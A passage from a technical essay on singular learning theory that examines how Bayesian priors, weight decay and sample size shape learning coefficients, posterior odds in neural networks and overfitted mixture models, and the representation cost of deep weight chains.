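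The prior's contribution stays constant as the number of examples n grows, so the volume term eventually outweighs it, but the constant can be large enough to decide the outcome for any dataset of realistic size. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1 for each weight, a difference of only 13.8 in squared norm (the sum of the squared weights) changes the prior density 1,000-fold. In a network with millions of weights, the squared norms of two solutions could easily differ by 1,000, which gives prior odds of e⁵⁰⁰. A volume advantage with Δλ = 5 would need about 10⁴³ examples to cancel those odds, because the volume term grows in proportion to log n, which is 9.2 for ten thousand examples and only 27.6 for a trillion.

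### A density that is zero or infinite at a solution

The exponent does change if the prior density itself follows a power law near the solution. Take a single weight between −1 and 1 with excess loss w², and a prior density proportional to |w|^(α−1) for some positive α. To integrate to one, the density must be (α/2)|w|^(α−1). The excess loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so

V(ε) = ∫ (α/2)|w|^(α−1) dw = (√ε)^α = ε^(α/2)

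and λ = α/2. With α = 1 the prior is flat, and λ has its usual value of 1/2. With α = 0.2 the density becomes infinite at zero, and λ is only 0.1. With α = 3 the density vanishes at zero, and λ is 1.5.

Watanabe's general theory gives the same answer. It uses a theorem of algebraic geometry to find coordinates in which the excess loss is a product of powers u^(2k) and the prior, including the stretching from the change of coordinates, is a product of powers u^h. λ is then the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k). In the example, k is 1 and h is α − 1.

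The effect of this kind of prior grows with the sample size n. Compared with a flat prior, α = 0.2 multiplies the posterior odds for the solution at zero by about n^0.4, which is 40 at n = 10,000 and 250 at n = 1,000,000. The learning coefficients of independent weights add, so ten such weights multiply the odds by n⁴. The Dirichlet prior on the shares of a mixture has the same power-law form near zero, so its hyperparameter can determine what happens to surplus groups.

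Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for analysts who want an objective prior, works against degenerate solutions. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly small changes in the parameters alter the model's distribution. At a degenerate solution, some changes have no effect to first order, so the density is zero. Suppose a model predicts y as w² plus noise, and the true mean is zero. The excess loss is proportional to w⁴, so a flat prior gives λ = 1/4. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |w|, which raises λ to 1/2. Watanabe notes that under this prior, λ is always at least half the number of parameters. Degenerate solutions then lose their advantage, and the model predicts much worse than with other priors.

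Most papers on neural networks assume a prior that rules out such effects. Graziani requires a strictly positive density. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) also requires this, at least at every parameter value that reproduces the true distribution. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, assume a smooth positive density when studying a language model. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, define the local coefficient from the loss, without a prior. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, mention that the posterior can also jump when a hyperparameter of the prior changes, but explicitly exclude such transitions.

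The assumption is harmless for Gaussian priors. But these papers can't show that priors in general have little influence when datasets are large, because the assumption excludes the priors whose influence grows.

### A density that excludes a solution

If the prior is zero throughout a solution's neighbourhood, V(ε) is also zero, however large that neighbourhood is. In the two-input model, a prior that forbids negative weights permanently rules out the solution (5, −4). Choosing an architecture has a similar effect, because leaving out a connection amounts to fixing its weight at zero.

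Graziani points out that when a solution lies on the edge of the permitted region, λ can depend on the shape of the boundary there. In the earlier example of the bowl a² + b², the solution is at the origin. If the prior permits only positive weights, it keeps a quarter of every small disc around the origin, so V(ε) shrinks by a constant factor and λ stays at 1. If the prior instead permits only weights with a > 0 and 0 < b < a², the permitted region narrows to a sharp point at the origin. Its area within √ε of that point is about ε^(3/2)/3, and λ rises to 1.5. A prior that is uniform wherever it is positive can therefore change the exponent.

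### A density that tightens as data accumulate

As the first section showed, weight decay with a fixed γ on the mean loss corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2γn). The penalty therefore shifts the log odds between A and B by nγ times the difference in their squared norms.

With n = 50,000 and γ = 0.0005 (0.001 in software that penalizes half the squared norm), the implied prior variance is 0.02. If B's squared norm is smaller by 10, the penalty contributes 50,000 × 0.0005 × 10 = 250 nats in B's favour. (One nat multiplies the odds by e.) If A has the advantage in volume with Δλ = 5, the volume term contributes 5 × log 50,000, or about 54 nats, in A's favour, so B is strongly favoured overall. With twice the data, the contributions would be 500 and 58 nats. The two terms are equal at about 9,100 examples, and the penalty is larger above that.

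The tightening prior also limits the volume advantage. Suppose Δλ = 5 because ten weights are free at A, whereas at B each of them raises the loss by w²/2. Weight decay pulls these weights towards zero, so they aren't really free at A any more. Integrating the two Gaussians shows that each weight multiplies the odds by √(1 + 1/(2γ)), which doesn't depend on n. The ten weights together contribute about 35 nats however large the dataset becomes, so the 54 nats from the usual formula overstate A's advantage.

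A and B have the same loss, but their loss plus penalty differs. A fixed γ acts like a small difference in fit, here 0.005 per example, and its effect on which solution is selected grows with more data.

A small norm and a large volume can also go together. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that stronger regularization of the squared norm led to lower estimates of λ. In that experiment, the penalty seems to have pushed training towards more degenerate solutions.

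### Inputs outside the training distribution

L(w) is an average over the training distribution, and K(w), V(ε) and λ are all derived from it. The theory therefore applies to two solutions that differ only on inputs outside that distribution. They have the same loss, but each has its own learning coefficient, and the posterior odds between them grow like n^(Δλ), where Δλ is the difference between their coefficients.

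The theory can't predict which of the two behaves better on those other inputs. The posterior moves towards whichever solution has the lower λ. If A follows the rule that the designers intended but B follows a shortcut and has the lower λ, more data of the same kind move the posterior further towards the shortcut. Watanabe notes that even on new data from the training distribution, the region with the lowest free energy doesn't always have the lowest generalization error.

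A region with a low λ can contain networks that behave very differently on unfamiliar images. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights on them add nothing to λ, but those weights affect the output once noise brightens the corners.

λ changes when the training distribution does. With 100 corner pixels and 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, the network has 25,600 such weights. Training images with varied corners could constrain them, and if the loss rose quadratically in every one of these directions, λ would increase by 12,800. If the designers know which inputs matter, the choice of training data is therefore a more direct way to influence behaviour on them than a search for degenerate solutions.

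### Whether the formula holds for finite datasets

The free energy formula describes the limit of infinite data. Watanabe remarks that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. Murfet says in the interview with Filan that nobody knows all the lower-order terms, so the predicted jumps of the posterior might not occur in real systems, and only experiments can show whether they do.

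Chen and colleagues ran such an experiment on a network small enough for a direct comparison. The network uses 18 parameters to compress six features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. In good solutions, the weight vectors of the features form regular polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7. The hexagon fits better, with a loss of 0.04819, but it constrains three more parameters, which raises λ to 8.5. The formula predicts that the posterior should favour the pentagon on small datasets and switch to the hexagon at about 600 examples.

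The researchers sampled from the posterior under a standard Gaussian prior, using ten datasets for each dataset size. The switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples. Below 400 examples, the posterior samples became hard to classify, and the researchers advise against reading much into the agreement there.

This is good evidence that the formula can work with far less data than the infinite limit assumes. But the two solutions differ in loss, so the experiment tests how volume trades off against fit, not how it competes with the prior when solutions fit equally well. The experiment also kept the prior fixed. Chen and colleagues include each region's prior mass in a constant, and they acknowledge that such constants can matter when n is small. In a large network, where the constants may amount to hundreds of nats, the same formula could be far off at any practical sample size.

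### Estimating λ in large networks

To apply the theory to a trained network, researchers need to know its λ, and exact values exist for only a few kinds of model. The method of Lau and colleagues measures how much the loss rises when the weights move randomly around the trained solution. They sample weights from a posterior in which a factor β, usually 1/log n, weakens the influence of the data. They then calculate

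estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the solution)

The idea is easiest to check for one weight with excess loss w²/2. The weakened posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβ), so the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives the correct value, 1/2. With n = 50,000, nβ is about 4,600, so an average excess loss of 0.01 would give an estimate of about 46.

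The method keeps the samples close to the solution by adding a Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights, which replaces the model's own prior. The estimate therefore measures the geometry of the loss, and does not include any change in λ that occurs because the model's own prior goes to zero or infinity at the solution.

The best estimates of λ come from deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices and whose true λ has a formula. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares several sampling methods on linear networks of similar sizes and finds that the ones that adapt their step size to each weight do best. The true λ is not available for ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues only compare estimates between networks trained in the same setting.

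Even in simple models, the estimates converge slowly. Imai (2019) shows in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* that the error of two related estimators shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand to a million examples would reduce it by less than a third. Imai tested one estimator on a mixture of two normal distributions fitted to data from a single normal distribution, where λ is 0.75. The average estimate over 1,000 simulations fell from 0.835 with 50 examples to 0.764 with 1,000. Individual estimates varied by about 0.14 at both sample sizes.

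Estimates of λ can also be too low because some directions are almost flat. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) fitted polynomials with up to about a thousand coefficients to 500 data points. The estimates were below half the number of coefficients, and they were lower when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Lakkapragada argues that restricting the inputs makes different coefficients equivalent, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical, so the true λ cannot depend on the interval's width. More likely, many coefficients had too little effect on the loss for a finite sample to constrain them.

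These difficulties occur together in language models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports estimates of λ in the hundreds for the Pythia models, which have millions to billions of parameters, and calls such values unrealistic. The estimates are also sensitive to the choice of β, which should cancel out in theory. Muta and Imaizumi proved a bound that can be used to check them: λ is at least half the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards at a minimum. An estimate of 500 is therefore too low if there are more than 1,000 such directions, even if the curvature is slight.

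Ji and colleagues examined how sampling behaves in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the region around the trained solution. When they tightened the localizing prior enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only that prior. They then restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same, moved one component of the network at a time, and calculated how strongly the loss curves in each direction.

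The curvatures formed a continuum, with no gap between constrained and free directions. As Ji and colleagues weighted the loss more heavily relative to the localizing prior, more directions counted as constrained. Over a hundredfold increase in that weighting, the estimate of λ grew about sixteenfold and never levelled off. In a model like this, researchers can't measure a single value of λ at a practical resolution, and the odds between two solutions needn't follow n^(Δλ) with a fixed exponent. Comparing similar networks under identical settings still gives evidence about which solution is more degenerate, but it doesn't yet show whether that solution's volume advantage is 50 nats or 5,000, which researchers would need to know to compare it with the prior.

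## Mixture models with too many components

In mixture models, the prior mass near each kind of solution can be calculated by hand, and a single hyperparameter determines which kind is most probable under the posterior.

A mixture model with k components has the density

f(x) = p₁ g(x | b₁) + p₂ g(x | b₂) + … + p_k g(x | b_k)

Component j has share p_j and d parameters, written b_j. If every component is a Gaussian with its own mean and variance, d is 2.

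Analysts often don't know how many groups a population contains. For example, earlier analyses of acidity measurements from 155 lakes in the north-eastern United States found anything from two to five groups (discussed in van Havre, White and colleagues, 2015, *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components*). One option is to fit an overfitted mixture, with more components than the population could plausibly need, and use the posterior to handle the extra ones.

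### Emptying and merging

Suppose the population is a single group with parameters b*, and an analyst fits two components, p g(x | b₁) + (1 − p) g(x | b₂). This model can reproduce the true density in two ways. In emptying, one component has a share of zero and the other has parameters b*, so the empty component's parameters can take any value. In merging, both components have parameters b*, so p can take any value. *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy* (Yamazaki, 2012) shows that these two sets of solutions meet at the points where one component is empty and has the same parameters as the other.

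The usual prior on the shares is the Dirichlet distribution, with a density proportional to

p₁^(α−1) · p₂^(α−1) · … · p_k^(α−1)

For two components this is a Beta(α, α) distribution. As with the power-law prior in the previous section, the density is flat for α = 1, and a smaller α favours shares near zero. The hyperparameter α can also differ between components.

Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, proved that the outcome depends on how α compares with d/2:

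- If every α is below d/2, the surplus components empty. The posterior probability that their combined share is below roughly 1/√n approaches one.
- If every α is above d/2, the posterior probability of emptying approaches zero, and components merge.

The theorem assumes that the component densities are smooth and distinguishable, and that the prior on the component parameters is continuous and positive. Rousseau and Mengersen point out that this is one of the few known cases in which the prior still affects the result in the limit of infinite data.

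### Where the threshold comes from

The proof compares the prior mass near the two kinds of solution. It counts only the settings whose excess loss is below about 1/n because, as in the previous section, the posterior concentrates on those settings.

When the surplus component empties, the excess loss grows with the square of its share, so the share contributes a factor of n^(−α/2), as the single weight did in the power-law example. The d parameters of the remaining component must each be within about 1/√n of their true values, which contributes a factor of n^(−d/2). The surplus component's parameters can take any value, so they contribute no factor of n. The product is n^(−(d+α)/2).

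For merging, the share is free. The weighted average of b₁ and b₂ must be within about 1/√n of b*, which again contributes n^(−d/2). The distance between b₁ and b₂ can be larger. If the two components move apart in opposite directions while their average stays in place, the first-order changes in the density cancel. What remains is proportional to the squared distance, so the components can be up to n^(−1/4) apart. In d directions this contributes n^(−d/4), and the total is n^(−3d/4). Dividing the two totals gives

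posterior odds of emptying over merging ≈ constant × n^((d − 2α)/4)

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is zero at α = d/2. With d = 4 and α = 1, the odds favour emptying by about n^0.5, or 100 to 1 at n = 10,000. With α = 4 they favour merging by about n, or 10,000 to 1.

A flat prior on the shares therefore leads to merging if each component has one parameter and to emptying if it has three or more. Setting α = 1/2, which gives Jeffreys' prior for the shares alone, leads to emptying whenever d is at least 2. Jeffreys' prior for a whole model has the opposite tendency, as the previous section showed.

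The effect grows with each surplus component, which contributes a factor of n^(−α/2) if it empties and n^(−d/4) if it merges. If ten components are fitted to three groups, with d = 2 and α = 0.1, emptying all seven surplus components is favoured over merging them by a factor of about n^3.15. The model has 29 free parameters, but Rousseau and Mengersen's formula gives an effective dimension of only 8.7, because each empty component counts as α parameters.

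The threshold is different, at α = 1, for someone who looks only for the peak of the posterior. The Dirichlet prior corresponds to a penalty of (1 − α) times the sum of the log shares. For α below 1, the penalty goes to minus infinity as a share approaches zero, so the peak is at an emptied solution for any d. For α above 1, it goes to plus infinity, so the peak can't have an empty component. With d = 4 and α = 1.5, the posterior as a whole moves towards emptying, but its peak has two components with substantial shares.

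### An independent calculation

Watanabe and Watanabe (2022) derived the same exponents using algebraic geometry in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures*. A multinomial distribution describes how often each of L outcomes occurs in repeated draws, such as rolls of an L-sided die. It has d = L − 1 free probabilities. Their theorem covers a two-component model when the true distribution is a single multinomial in which every outcome has positive probability.

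They show that the excess loss behaves like a simpler function,

m₁² + … + m_d² + p² (t₁⁴ + … + t_d⁴)

where p is the smaller of the two shares, the m's are the errors in the average of the two components, and the t's are the deviations of the smaller component from the truth. Each m² adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient λ, which makes d/2. The last term is a product, and it is small if either factor is small, so its contribution is the smaller of the two factors' coefficients. The factor p² has the coefficient α/2 under the Dirichlet prior, and the sum of fourth powers has d/4. The result is

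λ = d/2 + min(α/2, d/4)

λ equals (d + α)/2 when α is below the threshold and 3d/4 when it is above. Yamazaki gives the case d = 1 with binomial components, such as the number of heads in several tosses of a biased coin. The threshold is then 1/2, and λ is (1 + α)/2 below it and 3/4 above it. For mixtures in general, Yamazaki proves that a small enough α eliminates all surplus components and a large enough α keeps them in use.

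The prior on the component parameters can also move the threshold. Watanabe and Watanabe quote an earlier result for components that each describe M yes-or-no answers, with M at least 3. If the prior on each answer's probability is Beta(β, β), the threshold for α is the smaller of M/2 and βM/2. A β below 1 therefore lowers the threshold and makes merging easier. With such a β, the prior density is infinite at probabilities of zero and one.

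### What happens to the shares

Rousseau and Mengersen illustrated their theorem by fitting a two-component mixture model to data drawn from a single standard Gaussian, in one or two dimensions. The datasets had 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 observations.

| Components fitted | d | α compared with d/2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians with variance fixed at 1 | 1 | Above | Shares remain unstable, while both means approach zero |
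| Gaussians with free mean and variance | 2 | Equal | Shares vary between datasets |
| Two-dimensional Gaussians with free means and variances | More than 2 | Below | One component is effectively empty |

For the first two models, they also compared 60 datasets of 1,000 observations each. The results were less clear with 100 observations than with larger samples.

The instability in the first row follows from the same volume argument. When components merge, the data limit p(1 − p) times the squared distance between them, so the components can be farther apart when their shares are unequal. In d directions, this extra room multiplies the prior density of the share by (p(1 − p))^(−d/2). A Beta(α, α) prior then becomes a Beta(α − d/2, α − d/2) posterior in the limit of infinite data. With α = 1 and d = 1, as in the first row, the posterior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which is highest near zero and one.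 With α = 4 and d = 4, the standard deviation of the share rises from 0.17 under the prior to 0.22 in the limit, so the analyst is less certain about the share with infinite data than with none.

Rousseau and Mengersen's theorem does not cover the threshold, α = d/2. They conjecture that the posterior has no stable limit there, but also suggest that the surplus component might eventually empty. The simplified loss for multinomial mixtures supports a version of the second idea. At the threshold, the density of the smaller share is proportional to 1/p down to about 1/√n, so the logarithm of the share is spread evenly over that range. The median share is around n^(−1/4), or 0.18 with 1,000 observations and 0.03 with a million. The component empties, but so slowly that shares of very different sizes remain plausible in any realistic dataset. Yamazaki's binomial result is consistent with this,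 because at the threshold the posterior converges to the points where the two sets of solutions meet.

### The same density, but different clusters

Emptying and merging give the same density in the limit. They approach it at different speeds, because the expected error of the Bayesian prediction on new data is about λ/n. (The error here is the log-likelihood lost per observation relative to the true distribution.) With d = 4 and n = 10,000:

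| | Emptying (α = 1) | Merging (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning coefficient λ | 2.5 | 3 |
| Expected error | 0.00025 | 0.00030 |
| Smaller share | Shrinks like 1/√n | Keeps a spread-out distribution |
| Parameters of the surplus component | Almost unconstrained | Approach those of the real group |

The merged model needs 20% more data to reach the same accuracy. A model with a single component has λ = 2, so it would do better than either.

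The two solutions also cluster the data differently, which matters because analysts often use mixtures to sort observations into groups. A merged solution splits one real group between two nearly identical components, so a doctor could mistake one type of patient for two. When the extra component empties instead, nearly all of that group's observations go to one component.

How the analyst extracts the clusters also matters. Yamazaki shows that the single most probable assignment of observations to components never uses surplus components, whatever the prior. If two merged components each have a share of one half, each assignment of n observations between them has probability 2^(−n), whereas a solution that empties one component puts nearly all its probability on one assignment. But there are 2^n assignments between the merged components, and their combined probability can exceed that of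 the single assignment.

Yamazaki argues that this causes problems for Gibbs sampling, a standard method that alternates between drawing assignments and drawing parameters. When α is large, the sampler might stay near the emptied solutions even though the posterior favours merging. However, the argument compares individual assignments without counting how many there are of each kind. Rousseau and Mengersen's one-dimensional Gibbs sampling runs showed the unstable shares expected when components merge, so the problem may occur in some models but isn't inevitable.

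### Counting the groups in practice

Even when the surplus components' combined share of the data shrinks toward zero, counting the components that still have observations can give the wrong number of groups. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, distinguish components, which belong to the model, from clusters, which are components with at least one observation. A combined surplus share of 1/√n shrinks toward zero as n grows, but at n = 10,000 it is still 1% of the data, or 100 observations, so some surplus components still have members. Alamichel and colleagues prove that the posterior for the number of clusters need not converge to the true number in overfitted finite mixtures, including ones whose surplus shares vanish.

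van Havre and colleagues tried to make the count reliable by choosing a much smaller α. They simulated four populations with two or three Gaussian groups and fitted ten components, so the threshold was α = 1. Thirty samplers ran in parallel with values of α from 30 down to almost zero. Neighbouring samplers could exchange their current parameters, which helped those with a small α to escape from solutions where they would otherwise get stuck.

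With α above 5, no component was empty. As α decreased, the number of non-empty components declined only slightly until α neared 1, then fell steadily and levelled off at around α = 3 × 10⁻⁸, far below the theoretical threshold. With 200 observations, the sampler with the smallest α found the correct number of groups in all four examples. With 100 observations, it underestimated the number. In one example with three well-separated groups, it gave 87% probability to two groups and 13% to three. In another, it missed a group that made up 1% of the population and had no members in that sample.

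A tiny α penalizes real groups as well as surplus ones, which helps to explain these errors. Under the Dirichlet prior, each additional non-empty component multiplies the prior probability of an assignment by roughly α, a penalty of about 17 nats per group when α is 3 × 10⁻⁸. The exact odds of three groups against two should therefore keep falling in proportion to α, so the levelling off suggests that the samplers did not move freely between the two solutions.

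A more moderate choice can instead leave too many components. Van Havre and colleagues report that a textbook default of α = 1/k, or 0.1 for ten components, can leave several redundant, overlapping groups. Lu (2021), in *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model*, also warns that surplus components often keep a noticeable share in small to moderate samples. The theorem describes what the posterior approaches as data accumulate, but 100 or 200 observations can be too few for it to get close.

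### Infinitely many components

A Dirichlet process mixture has no upper limit on the number of components. One way to construct the components' shares is to break a random fraction off a stick of length one, then a random fraction off what remains, and so on. The concentration parameter, also written α, determines how small the pieces tend to be.

Ascolani (2026) shows in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* that when the data really come from K groups, the combined share of all components after the K-th vanishes at a rate close to 1/√n. This holds for every α, so there is no counterpart of the d/2 threshold. Ascolani relates this to the Dirichlet process being the limit of ordinary Dirichlet priors with M components and a hyperparameter of α/M each. As M grows, α/M drops below d/2 however large α is.

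The number of clusters still follows the prior. Ascolani proves that for large enough α the number grows in proportion to α log n, which is about 46 when α = 5 and there are 10,000 observations. But the share of observations in the surplus clusters shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, so there are K large clusters and many tiny ones. Ascolani concludes that the clustering is close to the true one and that the number of clusters is a poor summary of it. The data determine the shares only to a precision of about 1/√n, so the prior still influences any quantity that depends on finer detail, such as whether a component has one member or none.

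Another remedy is to give α its own prior. Alamichel and colleagues cite a proof that this can make the number of clusters consistent in Dirichlet process mixtures. They also extend a procedure that merges similar components and removes small ones after fitting, which recovers the correct number in several types of mixture.

### When the threshold moves

The value d/2 comes from comparing two specific costs, so changes to the prior or the model can change it.

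A repulsive prior gives low probability to components that are close together. Suppose its density is proportional to the distance between b₁ and b₂ raised to a power r. Merged components are about n^(−1/4) apart, so the repulsion multiplies the mass near merging by an extra factor of n^(−r/4). This raises the threshold from d/2 to (d + r)/2, so emptying occurs for a wider range of α. With d = 4 and r = 4, the threshold doubles from 2 to 4. But the prior also penalizes two real groups that are similar, at least until there is enough data to separate them.

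In a hidden Markov model, the groups are states, and the probability of the next state depends on the current one. A surplus state can be empty only if it is improbable from every real state. If the transitions out of each state have separate Dirichlet priors and there are three real states, the penalty factor for emptying a surplus state would be n^(−3α/2) instead of n^(−α/2), so the threshold for ordinary mixtures doesn't directly apply.

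*Testing Homogeneity for Normal Mixture Models* (Kariya and Watanabe, 2019) found a threshold of 1 for a mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1. One mean was fixed at zero and only the other was free, so d/2 would be 1/2. The paper used variational Bayes, which approximates the posterior by treating parameters and assignments as independent, but this approximation need not explain the difference. With one component fixed, the two can no longer move apart in opposite directions, and the excess loss is proportional to p²b², where p and b are the share and mean of the free component. The exact posterior weight then scales as n^(−α/2) for emptying and n^(−1/2) for merging, so the exact posterior also switches at α = 1.

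Kariya and Watanabe wanted to test whether a population has one group or two. Below the threshold, the second component has a tiny share and an arbitrary mean, so such a test detects outliers. Above it, the test detects two large groups with slightly different means. In simulations with α = 20, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate had a rate of 3.6% with 100 observations and 5.1% with 800.

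### Components of the wrong shape

All these results assume that the true distribution is a mixture of the kind the analyst fits. Real groups are rarely exactly Gaussian, and a skewed group may need several Gaussians to describe it. Van Havre and colleagues note that one analysis of an enzyme's activity in the blood of 245 people found two skewed groups, while another analysis of the same data found evidence for three to five components.

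More data make this worse. Suppose a one-dimensional population has a single skewed group, and a second Gaussian improves the fit by 0.001 per observation. With α = 0.1, the penalty for using that component is about 1.45 log n larger than the penalty for leaving it empty. The total improvement in fit, 0.001n, exceeds this difference at about 14,000 observations. A third component then improves the fit by a smaller amount, and so on. A smaller α only delays the use of these extra components. Alamichel and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Cai, Campbell and Broderick that, in models with a prior on the number of components, the posterior for that number diverges as data accumulate if the component family is wrong.

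A mixture model with too many components can still estimate the density well, so an analyst who only wants predictions has no reason to count components. Lu argues that it makes little sense to assume a finite number of groups in an infinitely large population, since new types should keep appearing at a slow rate. Neither argument helps a biologist who needs to know whether there are two types of patient or five.

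Miller and Dunson offer a more direct solution, the coarsened posterior, which conditions on the model producing data close to the observed data instead of exactly the observed data. Small errors in the shape of a component then no longer count as evidence for another component. Alamichel and colleagues report that this allows inference about the number of groups when an analyst fits Gaussian components to skewed groups. The analyst must choose how large a discrepancy to tolerate, and the method can merge neighbouring groups that differ by less than that.

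## What a prior on weights implies about the function learned

A Gaussian prior on a neural network's weights makes some functions more probable than others, because some functions need larger weights and some can be computed by many more weight settings. Both effects depend on how the prior treats redundant weights.

### How a Gaussian prior balances the layers

Suppose a network computes f(x) = abx, where a is the weight in the first layer and b the weight in the second. Only the product ab affects the output, so the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. But their squared norms are 2 and about 100, so a Gaussian prior strongly favours the first pair. Among all pairs whose product is β, the prior density is highest where both weights have magnitude √|β|. Similarly, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's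 output unchanged.

Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, derive a version of this balance for the whole posterior. They show that in a ReLU network without biases (constants that a neuron adds to its weighted sum), where every weight has the same prior variance, conditioning on the data changes the expected squared norm of every layer by the same amount. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the network has 8 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output. Its layers have 128, 256 and 16 weights, which are also their expected squared norms under the prior. If the data raise the first norm to 133, they raise the others to 261 and 21. The expected squared value of each weight therefore rises by an average of 4%, 2% and 31% in the three layers, so the weights of the small output layer move furthest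 from the prior.

### How it divides a neuron among copies

A network with surplus neurons can also split one neuron into several scaled copies. In a network with p inputs, one hidden layer and one output, each hidden neuron has p + 1 weights. If copy m multiplies all of these weights by √ρₘ, it contributes ρₘ times as much to the output as the original neuron, because the incoming and outgoing weights multiply each other. When the ρₘ sum to one, the copies together compute the same function as the original neuron and have the same total squared norm. The likelihood and the Gaussian prior density are therefore the same for every such split.

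The volume around each split can still differ. Kobialka and colleagues show that on the surface of exact copies, the shares ρ follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1/2. They then include nearby settings where the copies' weight vectors point in slightly different directions. A given angle covers more volume around a longer vector, which multiplies the density by ρₘ^(p/2) for each copy and changes the parameter to (p + 1)/2. This assumes that every copy can deviate by the same angle. If every copy could deviate by the same distance instead, the parameter would stay at 1/2.

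With two copies and one input, the Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2 makes every split equally likely. With 8 inputs, each copy's share has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of 0.16, which falls to 0.05 with 99 inputs. The prior alone would produce the same distribution of splits, because the shares of the total squared norm held by independent Gaussian neurons with p + 1 weights each also follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2. On this account, the data determine what the copies compute together, and the prior determines the split between them, just as it determined the position along the line in the two-input model.

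The copies resemble merged components in a mixture, which also share a fixed total. But an analyst chooses a mixture's hyperparameter α, whereas (p + 1)/2 follows from the number of weights per neuron. Also, no one has proved that the mixture threshold of d/2 has a counterpart in networks. Kobialka and colleagues fix in advance which neurons copy which, so their result can't show whether a surplus neuron is more likely to shut off or to copy a useful one.

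### Why individual weights look like the prior

In a wide network, the posterior distribution of a single weight can be almost identical to its prior even though the data have determined the function. Kobialka and colleagues show this for a linear network with one input x and M hidden neurons. Each neuron has two weights, and the network's output is x times the sum over neurons of the product of those weights. If the data fix that sum at β, the variance of each weight approaches the prior variance as M grows, and the covariance between the two weights of a neuron is β/M. With β = 1, a prior variance of 1 and 100 neurons, the correlation within each pair is about 0.01. Yet the sum of the 100 products, which has a standard deviation of 10 under the prior, is exactly 1 under the posterior.

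In larger networks, the weights can move in many directions, at least by small steps, without changing the outputs on the training data, so the posterior roughly keeps the prior variance along those directions. Most individual weights lie partly along such directions, so their distributions look like the prior too.

To test these predictions, the researchers sampled the posterior of networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons. On a dataset of 1,503 airfoil measurements, they used 10,000 independent samplers to collect 10 million samples. Weights in the middle layers closely followed the Gaussian prior, while many weights in the input and output layers had narrow distributions or several peaks. In a much smaller network with one hidden layer, the weights showed distinct symmetric patterns. The weights in the larger networks were still correlated in complex ways, and if their individual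 distributions hardly differ from the prior, the information from the data would be in those correlations.

Networks with prior-like weights still predicted well. On the airfoil data, ten samplers had a typical error of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for an ensemble of 125 conventionally trained networks that took about as much computing time. The difference was slight for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, where the samplers reached 82.7% accuracy and the conventional ensemble 82.2%, with ten members each. These tests used ordinary held-out data, so they don't contradict the poor results of Bayesian networks on corrupted images.

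### The cheapest way to compute a function

Minimizing the loss plus a weight penalty produces a single network, though many weight settings can compute the same function. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, define the representation cost of a function as the smallest penalty among all weight settings that compute it. Minimizing the loss plus the weight penalty gives the same functions as minimizing the loss plus the representation cost, because a network with a larger penalty than its function requires could switch to weights with a smaller penalty without changing its predictions.

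For a product of two weights, take half the sum of the squares as the penalty:

½(a² + b²) = |ab| + ½(|a| − |b|)²

The last term is zero when the weights have equal size, so the representation cost of β = ab is |β|. For a chain of L weights with the product β, the average of the squared weights is at least their geometric mean, |β|^(2/L). Multiplying by L/2 gives

cost = (L/2) · |β|^(2/L)

With L = 1, the penalty is the usual squared one. With L = 2, it is the absolute value, which corresponds to a Laplace prior. Longer chains penalize small values even more heavily relative to large ones. Reducing β from 1 to 0.01 divides the penalty by 10,000 for L = 1, by 100 for L = 2 and by about 22 for L = 3.

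Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) use this in *Deep Weight Factorization* to train sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. They replace every weight with a product of D factors and apply ordinary weight decay to the factors. They prove that the resulting problem has the same local and global minima as the original network with a penalty on the sum of |w|^(2/D) over its weights. The network can still compute the same functions, so the factorization changes only how much each one is penalized.

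### Depth and the equal-inputs example

In the two-input model, x₁ and x₂ were always equal in training, and the data determined only the sum β of their weights. Now give each input its own chain of L weights, whose product replaces the single weight, and apply weak weight decay so that the sum stays close to β. For β = 1, the costs are:

| Products for x₁ and x₂ | Prediction on (1, −1) | Cost for L = 1 | Cost for L = 2 | Cost for L = 3 |
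|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.89 |
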